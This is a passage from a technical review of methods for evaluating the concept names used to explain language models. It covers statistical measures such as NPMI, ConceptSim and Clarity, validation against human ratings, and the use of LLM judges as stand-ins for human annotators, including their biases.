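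For reliability, they first calculated every measure twice and correlated the results, requiring at least 0.9. Only the GPT-4 score fell short, because GPT-4's output varies between runs. The other measures pass this part of the test easily because a fixed formula always gives the same result for the same texts.

The more demanding part compares results from different batches of text, using a coefficient called Cronbach's alpha:

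α = J/(J − 1) × (1 − Σσⱼ²/σ²)

J is the number of batches, σⱼ² is the variance of the concepts' scores in batch j, and σ² is the variance of their totals over all batches. If the batches rank the concepts alike, the totals vary a lot and alpha is close to 1. The pass mark was again 0.9. With ten batches whose scores vary equally, an average correlation of only 0.47 between batches reaches it. Two word co-occurrence measures closely related to NPMI still failed.

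A concept that fired on the names of compass directions shows why embeddings did better. *Evaluating Concept-based Explanations of Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that cosine similarity ranked it first of the 200 concepts. A co-occurrence measure ranked it 172nd, because a passage that mentions "north" often mentions no other direction.

A valid measure should correlate with human ratings, as in the table above, and with other measures of the same quality, but much less with measures of a different quality. Here the different quality was faithfulness, which is how much the language model's output changes when someone alters the concept inside the model. Measures of faithfulness correlated with one another at about 0.5 on average, but with measures of readability at only 0 to 0.3. A readable concept is therefore not much more likely than an unreadable one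 to affect the model's output.

### ConceptSim

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to whole texts with a measure called ConceptSim. It groups a concept's firing strengths into a high and a low cluster, and treats the concept as firing on the texts in the high cluster. The embedding model Sentence-BERT then turns each of those texts into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs.

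The study compares five ways of extracting 20 concepts from text classifiers, including the researchers' own method, ClassifSAE. Because texts are more alike in some collections than in others, it adjusts the scores so that 0 means the texts on which a concept fires are no more alike than random pairs from the same collection. ClassifSAE had the highest average score for six of the seven language models tested. For GPT-J, it scored 0.47, compared with 0.06 for another method, HI-Concept. But removing a HI-Concept concept changed GPT-J's prediction in 26% of the texts on which that concept fired, compared with 12% for ClassifSAE. This is another sign that coherent concepts don't necessarily have much influence on a model's predictions.

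Le Bail and colleagues cite Li and colleagues for the link between cosine similarity and human judgment. That evidence is about short lists of words, so we can't infer from it how well ConceptSim works for whole texts. A text usually has many properties, and a good concept may concern only one of them. Three reviews of long waits at a sushi bar, a pizzeria and a hotel breakfast may have fairly different vectors, while three reviews of sushi bars may have similar vectors even if one praises the fish, one complains about prices and one is about parking. ConceptSim will therefore probably give higher scores to concepts about a text's subject than to concepts about its other properties.

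It also penalises broad concepts. One of the five methods produced concepts that were active on every text, and these scored close to 0, as the adjustment guarantees. A correct name such as "mentions food" would get a similar score in restaurant reviews. A low score is reasonable if the aim is to find specific concepts, but it isn't evidence that the name is wrong.

An evaluator can make the score more informative by comparing the texts each concept fires on with random texts from the same class. If a concept fires on sports articles that are no more alike than random sports articles, their similarity comes from the class rather than from anything more specific.

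### Label accuracy and usefulness

Model builders always know how accurately their model predicts the label, so it is tempting to treat accuracy as evidence that the concepts are good. Debole and colleagues' results for celebrity photographs were a warning against this, and so are their results for photographs of 200 bird species:

| Source of the concept labels used in training | Label prediction (F1) | Match with expert concepts (AUC) |
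|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| CLIP similarity scores, with a trained concept layer | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Answers from the LLaVA model | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Objects located by Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| CLIP similarity scores, used directly | 0.27 | 0.25 |

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a concept scores higher on an image that has the property than on one that lacks it. Guessing gives 0.5. Some of the values are oddly below 0.5, which means that those concepts tend to rank images the wrong way round. Even so, someone who chose a model by its label prediction would prefer the second to the fourth, although the fourth model's concepts match the experts' far better.

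The gap was larger still on computer-drawn shapes, where the model in the second row detected red pill-shaped objects with an F1 of 0.96, but its concepts had an AUC of only 0.31. Debole and colleagues also suggest that a larger vocabulary can raise accuracy by carrying more information about the label, even if the concepts are meaningless. If so, accuracy is a poor basis for comparing vocabularies of different sizes.

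Both datasets consist of images, and the results may differ for text. But the mechanism doesn't depend on images, and the restaurant names that only restated the rating are a similar case in text.

Besides accuracy, another kind of usefulness is steering a language model. The weak correlation that Wang and colleagues found between steering and interpretability has a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. The correlation was 0.54 among autoencoders that used about 50 features at a time and −0.22 among those that used about 520. Each group had only 15 autoencoders, so the negative correlation could easily be due to chance. A language model judge produced the interpretability scores, so we can't tell from this study whether names that people find clear are better for steering.

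### Clarity

If accuracy can hide bad concepts, one remedy is to combine it with a measure of whether the concepts are right. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, do this for concept bottleneck models of images. Their score is the harmonic mean of three numbers:

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

S is sparsity, the share of concepts that are inactive for an average image. P is precision, the share of active concepts that the reference labels confirm, and A is label accuracy. Clarity is the harmonic mean of the three, so it stays low if any of them is low. One bird model had an accuracy of 0.77, a sparsity of 0.84 and a precision of 0.15. Its Clarity was 0.32, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.58. Another model was less accurate, at 0.70, but had a sparsity of 0.96 and a precision of 0.53, so its Clarity was higher, at 0.69.

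In the human study, 50 people each saw 30 bird images with the concepts a model had used for them. They rated whether the model had classified each image correctly, from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). The researchers called a model's average rating its trust score and correlated it with several measures.

| Measure | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
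| Precision | 0.94 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 |
| Label accuracy | −0.47 |

These correlations are based on the averages of only eight models. The approximate 95% intervals are 0.86 to 0.996 for Clarity and 0.70 to 0.99 for precision, so the study doesn't establish that Clarity is better than precision alone. The negative correlation for accuracy could also be due to chance. The models also fall into two groups. Those trained on expert concept labels averaged 0.79 for trust and 0.56 for Clarity, while those that relied on a vision-language model averaged −0.03 and 0.25. Any measure that separates the two groups will have a high correlation.

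The trust score also doesn't measure understanding, because it would go up even if someone were almost sure that a model is right when it is wrong. The study supports checking concept precision instead of relying on accuracy. But this requires reference labels for every concept, so Clarity saves little human work on a new collection of texts.

### How to validate a measure

Before replacing people with a cheap measure, an evaluator should have people rate a sample of names and then compare the two sets of scores. The comparison has to match the intended use. Someone choosing a naming system needs a measure that ranks systems correctly, while someone cleaning up a vocabulary needs one that finds the bad names. In this invented example, three systems have four names each:

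| System | Human ratings of its names (1 to 5) | Average | Scores of the same names | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 4, 2 | 4.0 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.73 | 0.70 |
| B | 4, 4, 3, 1 | 3.0 | 0.48, 0.50, 0.49, 0.53 | 0.50 |
| C | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 2.0 | 0.28, 0.29, 0.31, 0.32 | 0.30 |

The measure's average scores for the systems agree perfectly with the average human ratings, so it ranks the systems correctly. But within each system, a name with the lowest human rating has the highest score. Deleting the four lowest-scoring names would remove every name from system C, including two acceptable ones, and keep the bad names in A and B.

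A single correlation over all 12 names would look acceptable, at 0.49, because the differences between systems hide the reversed order within them. The evaluator therefore has to calculate the correlation separately within each system. Studies that mix neurons with sparse autoencoder features need the same check.

Disagreement between raters limits how highly a measure can correlate with their average rating. If that average has a reliability of 0.69, as it did with three raters in the Atlas study, even a perfect measure of the quality behind the ratings would correlate with it at only about √0.69, or 0.83, so a correlation of 0.60 is better than it first appears. A more direct comparison is to correlate one rater's ratings with the average of the others, then correlate the measure with that same average. If the rater's correlation is 0.75 and the measure's is 0.45, the measure is a poor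 replacement for even one rater.

The correlation also needs an interval, because another sample of names could give a different value. With 100 rated names, the evaluator draws 100 from the list at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the correlation. After doing this a thousand times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For a correlation of 0.50, the interval would run from roughly 0.25 to 0.69 with 50 names and from 0.39 to 0.60 with 200.

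What the evaluator resamples determines which uncertainty the interval covers. Hoyle and colleagues resampled the ratings of each topic, so their intervals show how much the result depends on the raters, but not on the choice of topics. To compare two measures, the evaluator should calculate both on every resample and look at the interval for their difference.

If a measure will be used to screen out bad names, the evaluator should also count how many bad names it catches. Suppose people consider 20 of 100 names bad, and 12 of those are among the 20 names with the lowest scores. Picking 20 names at random would catch about 4, so the measure saves work, but it misses 8 bad names and flags 8 good ones. A person should read the flagged names before deleting any, and should also read a random sample of the rest.

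Finally, a measure can stop agreeing with human judgment once builders optimise for it. If they choose the version of a system with the highest NPMI, they will tend to select for unfamiliar words that always occur together, as well as for any real improvement. The evaluator therefore needs new human ratings whenever the type of system changes or builders have used the measure to choose between versions.

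## Using language models as stand-ins for human judges

Word counts, embeddings and accuracy all ignore the wording of a concept name. A large language model can read the name, so it can take the same test as a person and answer in the same form. Researchers give such LLM judges several kinds of work:

- Rating a name. The model sees a name with its texts or words and gives a score, such as 1 to 5 for how well they fit.
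- Applying a name. The model reads new texts and decides whether each has the property, as an annotator would.
- Choosing between names or concepts. The model sees two or more and picks the best.

Having language models rank concepts is quick, but the results need to be compared with chance. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that model judges ranked its method's concepts first in 66.7% of comparisons. Chance would give 50% with two methods and 25% with four. In the same study, people used pictures of the concepts to work out what a classifier had predicted. They were right 78% of the time, against 54% with concepts from a clustering method. This is good evidence for the concepts, but it comes from a different task, so it doesn't show that people would share the judges' preferences.

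### The ProxAnn protocol

In PROXANN, Hoyle and colleagues gave people and language models the same work, which imitates how a researcher develops a category and applies it:

1. Name. The judge reads seven documents and 15 keywords from one topic and writes a name for the category they share.
2. Fit. The judge reads seven further documents, one at a time, and scores each from 1 (doesn't fit the name) to 5 (fits). These documents cover the topic's whole range, and one has almost no connection with it.
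3. Rank. The judge orders the same seven documents by how well they represent the category.

The documents in the first step don't all come from the very top of the topic's list, which makes overly narrow names less likely.

For the fit step, the researchers weight each possible score by the probability the language model gives it. A model that puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 therefore scores the document 4.4. Ordering seven documents at once is awkward for a model, so it compares them two at a time, which makes 21 pairs. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the results into one strength s per document:

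P(document i beats document j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A document with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. The researchers ran all the steps five times, with a new name each time, and averaged the answers.

The human study covered two collections, Wikipedia articles and summaries of US congressional bills. For each collection, it used eight topics from each of three topic models, Mallet (a classical model), CTM (a neural model) and BERTopic (which groups documents by their embeddings). At least three crowd workers per topic passed the attention checks, including a review of kitchen sponges hidden among the documents.

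| Source of the topics | Alpha, fit | Alpha, rank |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Mallet | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Wikipedia, CTM | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Wikipedia, BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Bills, Mallet | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Bills, CTM | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Bills, BERTopic | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Wikipedia, six clusters built from known labels | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The last row shows that people can do the task consistently when the documents really share a category. The lower figures therefore come mostly from the topics or the subject matter. Each worker also made up their own name for the topic, so disagreement can start there. Someone who calls a topic "energy tax policy" and someone who calls it "renewable energy" will score a document about wind farms differently.

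These figures may overstate how well ordinary readers agree. Workers were told to give the answers most other people would agree with, and those whose rankings closely matched the others' earned a bonus.

### Testing whether a model can replace a person

To decide whether the models were good enough, Hoyle and colleagues used a procedure from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). It leaves out one person at a time and asks who is closer to the remaining people, that person or the model. The main result is the advantage probability:

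advantage probability = comparisons in which the model is at least as close as the left-out person / all comparisons

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl score a review 5, 4 and 2 for "long wait", and the model scores it 4. Distance here is the root mean squared difference from the other two people's scores.

| Person left out | That person's distance | Model's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (5) | 2.24 | 1.41 |
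| Ben (4) | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Carl (2) | 2.55 | 0.71 |

The model is at least as close in all three comparisons. After many texts, a significance test compares the model with each person separately, and the model passes if it succeeds against more than half of them. Hoyle and colleagues allowed a tolerance of 0.1, so a model could pass while being slightly worse than a person.

Each worker had judged only seven documents, too few for the test, so the researchers combined different workers' answers into three artificial annotators with 168 documents each. On single documents, five of the six language models had advantage probabilities between 0.52 and 0.67 for fit and between 0.57 and 0.71 for rank. The small Llama 3.1 8B had advantage probabilities of only 0.22 and 0.30 for fit on the two collections.

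Hoyle and colleagues conclude that the best models are statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator, but a model can pass this test because the human labels are poor. Inconsistent annotators are easier to outperform. The five models had higher fit results on the bills (0.61 to 0.67) than on Wikipedia (0.52 to 0.57), although people agreed far less about the bills.

Averaging each model's score over five runs probably helps the models too. If the other two people answer 3 and 5, a score of 4 is at a distance of 1.00 from them, while a person who answers 5 is at 1.41. An averaged score will often land in the middle like this, but a person has to give a whole number. Rounding the score from a single run would make the comparison fairer.

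*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* covered ten datasets, six models and four prompting methods, and found that models could replace human judges only in some cases. Closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones, and the quality of the judgments depended on the prompting method.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) does not require the same people to annotate every text, a requirement that forced Hoyle and colleagues to invent annotators. It draws random samples of texts and several human answers for each, then swaps one of those answers for the model's. If agreement in the mixed panel is not meaningfully lower than in the all-human panel, the model may take one person's place. For example, suppose an evaluator accepts a loss of up to 0.05 in alpha, and alpha is 0.60 for people alone and 0.58 for the mixed panel. The model passes if the resampling also rules out a loss larger than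 0.05. About 100 texts were often enough. On real data, models passed in about half of the setups. The result depended mainly on the task, so a model's pass on restaurant reviews is weak evidence that it would pass on news articles.

### Ranking topics

Evaluators often want to identify bad topics or names, which is harder than scoring single documents. Hoyle and colleagues scored each topic by how well the topic model's order of the seven documents matched the judge's. They then compared the ranking of topics based on people's answers with rankings from other sources. The table gives Kendall's tau for some of these comparisons.

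| Source of the ranking | Wikipedia, fit | Bills, fit | Wikipedia, rank | Bills, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word coherence (NPMI) | −0.15 | 0.01 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.35 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| One left-out person | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Word coherence has almost no relation to the human scores. The larger models match those scores about as closely as one left-out person does, but that isn't very close. Even a tau of 0.48 means only 74% of pairs are in the same order. With only 24 topics per collection, the standard errors are 0.09 to 0.18, which is too large to tell from the table which of the larger models is best.

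Averages over many topics were steadier. On Wikipedia, the language models ranked the three topic models in the same order as people did, and on the bills the order was nearly the same. An LLM judge is therefore more useful for choosing between systems than for deciding which names to delete.

### What one stand-in cannot show

Disagreement between readers is one of the best signs that a concept name is bad, but a language model standing in for one reader can't reveal it. Hoyle and colleagues call this a primary limitation of their method.

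Suppose five people apply "professional service" to a review of polite but slow waiters, and three say yes. The split shows that the name has more than one reading. A model that always gives the majority answer would answer yes, and would do well on the alternative annotator test because its answers are closer to most people's than either dissenter's are. If five copies of that model replaced the five people, they would agree on every text, even when the name is ambiguous. The two replacement tests therefore support replacing one member of a panel, but not the whole panel.

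Running one model several times doesn't show how much readers would disagree, because its answers may vary only through random word sampling. Disagreement between different models is a better sign, since Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed more on texts that divided people. But models trained on similar data can share a reading that many people would reject, so each name in a sample still needs at least three human annotators.

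### Recent comparisons with people

Several studies of sparse autoencoders check an LLM judge against people and then use the judge on more features. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people's predictions of which texts activate a feature with GPT-5-mini's. In *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) and *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025), people and GPT-4o sorted features into types and rated their interpretability from 1 to 5.

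*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model's ratings of more complicated explanations. The paper's system describes what makes a feature fire, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might fire on "cat" and make "cute" and "lovely" more likely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the explanations of the connection from 1 to 5, and two researchers rated their plausibility without seeing DeepSeek's scores or each other's.

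| Study | Human sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 30 features, three people, 450 decisions each | 97.3% of decisions match, scores correlate at 0.74 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 100 features | 91% of ratings identical, 7% one point apart, 2% two points apart |
| Shi and colleagues | 100 features | Similar shares of each type, most ratings less than two points apart |
| Liu and colleagues | 40 features, two people | Rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78, same pass decision for 95% and 92.5% |

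Liu and colleagues provide the most informative comparison because they also compared the two people with each other. The two people's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.87, and their pass decisions matched for 92.5% of features, so the judge agreed with each person nearly as well as they agreed with each other. The sample deliberately included features with low, middling and high scores, which makes correlations higher than they would be among features of similar quality. The ratings also measure plausibility, and a plausible explanation of a feature can be false.

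Shi and colleagues' results are the weakest support for using language models in place of human judges. People and GPT-4o could each call half of the features clear and still agree on only half of the individual features, which is the agreement expected from guessing. The ratings are also weak evidence. Scores for these features averaged above 4.4, so a judge that gave every feature a 4 would rarely be two points away from anyone.

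Zeng and colleagues compared ratings feature by feature and found identical ratings for 91% of features, which is impressive. But their features averaged 4.44 at one setting, and when most scores are 4 or 5, many will match by chance. To tell how much of the 91% is real agreement, we would need a chance-corrected coefficient and to know how often two people gave the same rating.

For the Atlas library, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* charts people's ratings of 50 passages next to the judge's ratings of 2.93 million. The charts show how common each average rating was, but not whether people and the judge gave similar ratings to the same passage. Comparing their ratings of the same 50 passages would show this, and also whether the judge is consistently stricter. If people rated every concept half a point higher than the judge did, the ranking of concepts would be the same,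 but the number that reach a cut-off of 4 would differ.

### When decisions match but scores don't

In Jin and colleagues' study, 97.3% of decisions matched, but the correlation between scores was only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 for the three annotators. The correlation can be this low despite the high agreement because each feature's score is the share of 15 predictions that were correct, and most features scored so high that one or two changed answers could move a feature past many others.

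This invented example has ten features with 15 texts each. The rows give the number of correct predictions.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| Person | 14 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 12 |

If the judge and the person differ on four of the 150 decisions, they agree on 97.3%. The correlation between their scores is 0.77, but it falls to 0.40 without feature 10, which was hard for both.

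An evaluator who wants an average for a whole system can rely on the high match. One who wants to find the worst names should look at the correlation and use more than 15 texts per name, because with 15, one changed answer moves a score by nearly 7 percentage points. With 60, it would move the score by less than 2.

Jin and colleagues' test also covers more than judging, because the annotators, like the language models, wrote their own descriptions from the feature's examples before making predictions. The high match therefore shows that people and models reached nearly the same predictions from separate descriptions, but it doesn't show that they would apply a given name in the same way.

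### Fluent names and names by the same model

A judge may reward a name for being well written. "Extended service delays" looks more polished than "waiting ages for food", but a reader of restaurant reviews would learn the same from either. Rewarding polish would favour machine-written names, and the risk is greater when the judge is the model that wrote them. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research on models favouring their own output. None of the comparisons in the table measures the size of the effect for concept names.

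To measure the effect of wording, an evaluator can write a plain and a polished version of each of 50 names, keeping the meaning the same, and have the judge rate both. The average ratings for the two versions should be nearly equal. It also helps to include fluent distractors, such as "praises the relaxed pace of the meal" for reviews that complain about slow service. Distractors worked well with people in the Atlas study, but an LLM judge may not reject them.

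The usual remedy for self-preference is to use a second model as judge. Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write and score the explanations, and revise them up to ten times based on the scores. They then gave the final explanations for 250 features to GPT-5.6-Sol, with the same evidence and rules but without the first judge's scores. The two judges agreed on whether to pass 87.1% of the descriptions of what a feature encourages and 80.4% of the explanations of the connection. For the latter, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.65.

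The results didn't depend entirely on the first judge, but about one in five decisions on the connection changed. The reported agreement also doesn't show which way the decisions changed. If two judges disagree about 20 names, and the judge that wrote the names passes 17 of them, a bias is likely, while an even split would suggest noise.

Even 17 out of 20 could mean that the first judge is lenient with everyone. Having each model judge both sets of names separates the two explanations, especially with human ratings for comparison. These averages are invented:

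| Judge | Names by model A | Names by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Model B | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| People | 3.9 | 4.0 |

Model A rates its own names 0.5 points higher than the other set, while people rate them 0.1 points lower. An evaluator who used only model A as a judge would choose the set that people rated lower.

In the Atlas pipeline, Mistral-Small-3.1 wrote the tags and the names, and also scored the coherence of each group of tags. Guide Labs used those scores to drop about 17,000 of 80,000 groups. If the model misinterpreted a technical term when tagging, the same error could lead it to score the resulting group as coherent and then give it a wrong name. Only a human judge or a different model would be likely to catch the error.

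A better safeguard is to replace the judge's opinion, where possible, with an observation. To test descriptions of what makes a feature fire, Liu and colleagues had a model write fitting texts and near misses, then recorded whether the feature fired. Polished wording alone can't improve a description's score on this test. Across 250 features, revising the descriptions raised the share of fitting texts that triggered the feature from 87% to 94%, and the share of near misses that didn't trigger it from 80% to 93%. A model can still write test texts that are too easy, so someone should read a sample of the near misses.

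### Changes of order, prompt and model

When a judge compares two texts labelled A and B, it may favour one label. Hoyle and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities, which cancels a constant preference. Suppose a judge gives the first text an 80% chance of winning regardless of content. Each text then gets 80% when it comes first and 20% when it comes second, which averages to 50%. This judge produces a tie for every pair, so its averaged scores give no information about how the texts compare. Reporting how often the winner changes with the order would show how serious the problem is.

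The effect of a changed prompt is harder to correct, because there is no opposite prompt to average with. Shi and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both used GPT-4o to rate features from the same small Llama model, but with different instructions. In Shi and colleagues' study, their own autoencoder scored above 4.4 and a standard design scored between about 3.7 and 4.0. In Zeng and colleagues' study, the same two designs scored 4.25 and 4.15, so the lead shrank from roughly half a point to a tenth. Zeng and colleagues also retrained the autoencoders and drew new features, so the prompt may not be the cause. Either way, scores from two studies aren't comparable just because both used GPT-4o.

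Replacing the judge with a closely related model can matter much less. When Jin and colleagues rescored their features with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, the average score for each of five autoencoder designs changed by less than 0.01, and the designs stayed in the same order. The two judges' scores for individual features correlated at 0.81 to 0.94. But the top three designs were within 0.007 of one another under either judge, and scores varied by about as much between repeated training runs of the same design, so the unchanged order of those three is weak evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on which of the two judges is used.

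The practical remedy is to keep a fixed set of names and texts with human answers and rerun the model judge on it whenever the prompt or model changes. The results of *AltRA-Test* suggest that about 100 items is a reasonable starting size. The set should not be used to improve the prompt.

### Specialised texts

Language models can agree less with people outside general subjects. In Hoyle and colleagues' study, Qwen 2.5 72B's rankings of topics by fit had a tau of 0.48 with people's rankings on Wikipedia, but 0.22 on congressional bills. Hoyle and colleagues suggest the agreement was lower because the bills require more background knowledge and because they had tuned the prompts on answers about Wikipedia.

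The human judges are a third possible cause. On the bills, one left-out crowd worker's ranking had a tau of only 0.09 with the others', so the human ranking may have been too noisy for any judge to match. In Nakamura and colleagues' small comparison, specialists nearly always agreed on texts that crowd workers found hard. If specialists provided the reference labels, a model that knows the subject might score better than it does here, and one that copies common misunderstandings would score worse.

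An evaluator who works with medical notes or legislation should have specialists label a sample from that collection, then tune the prompt on one half and test the judge on the other. Hoyle and colleagues leave the comparison with experts to future work, so how much this improves the judge is unknown. Their study was entirely in English, so a judge for reviews in another language needs its own test.
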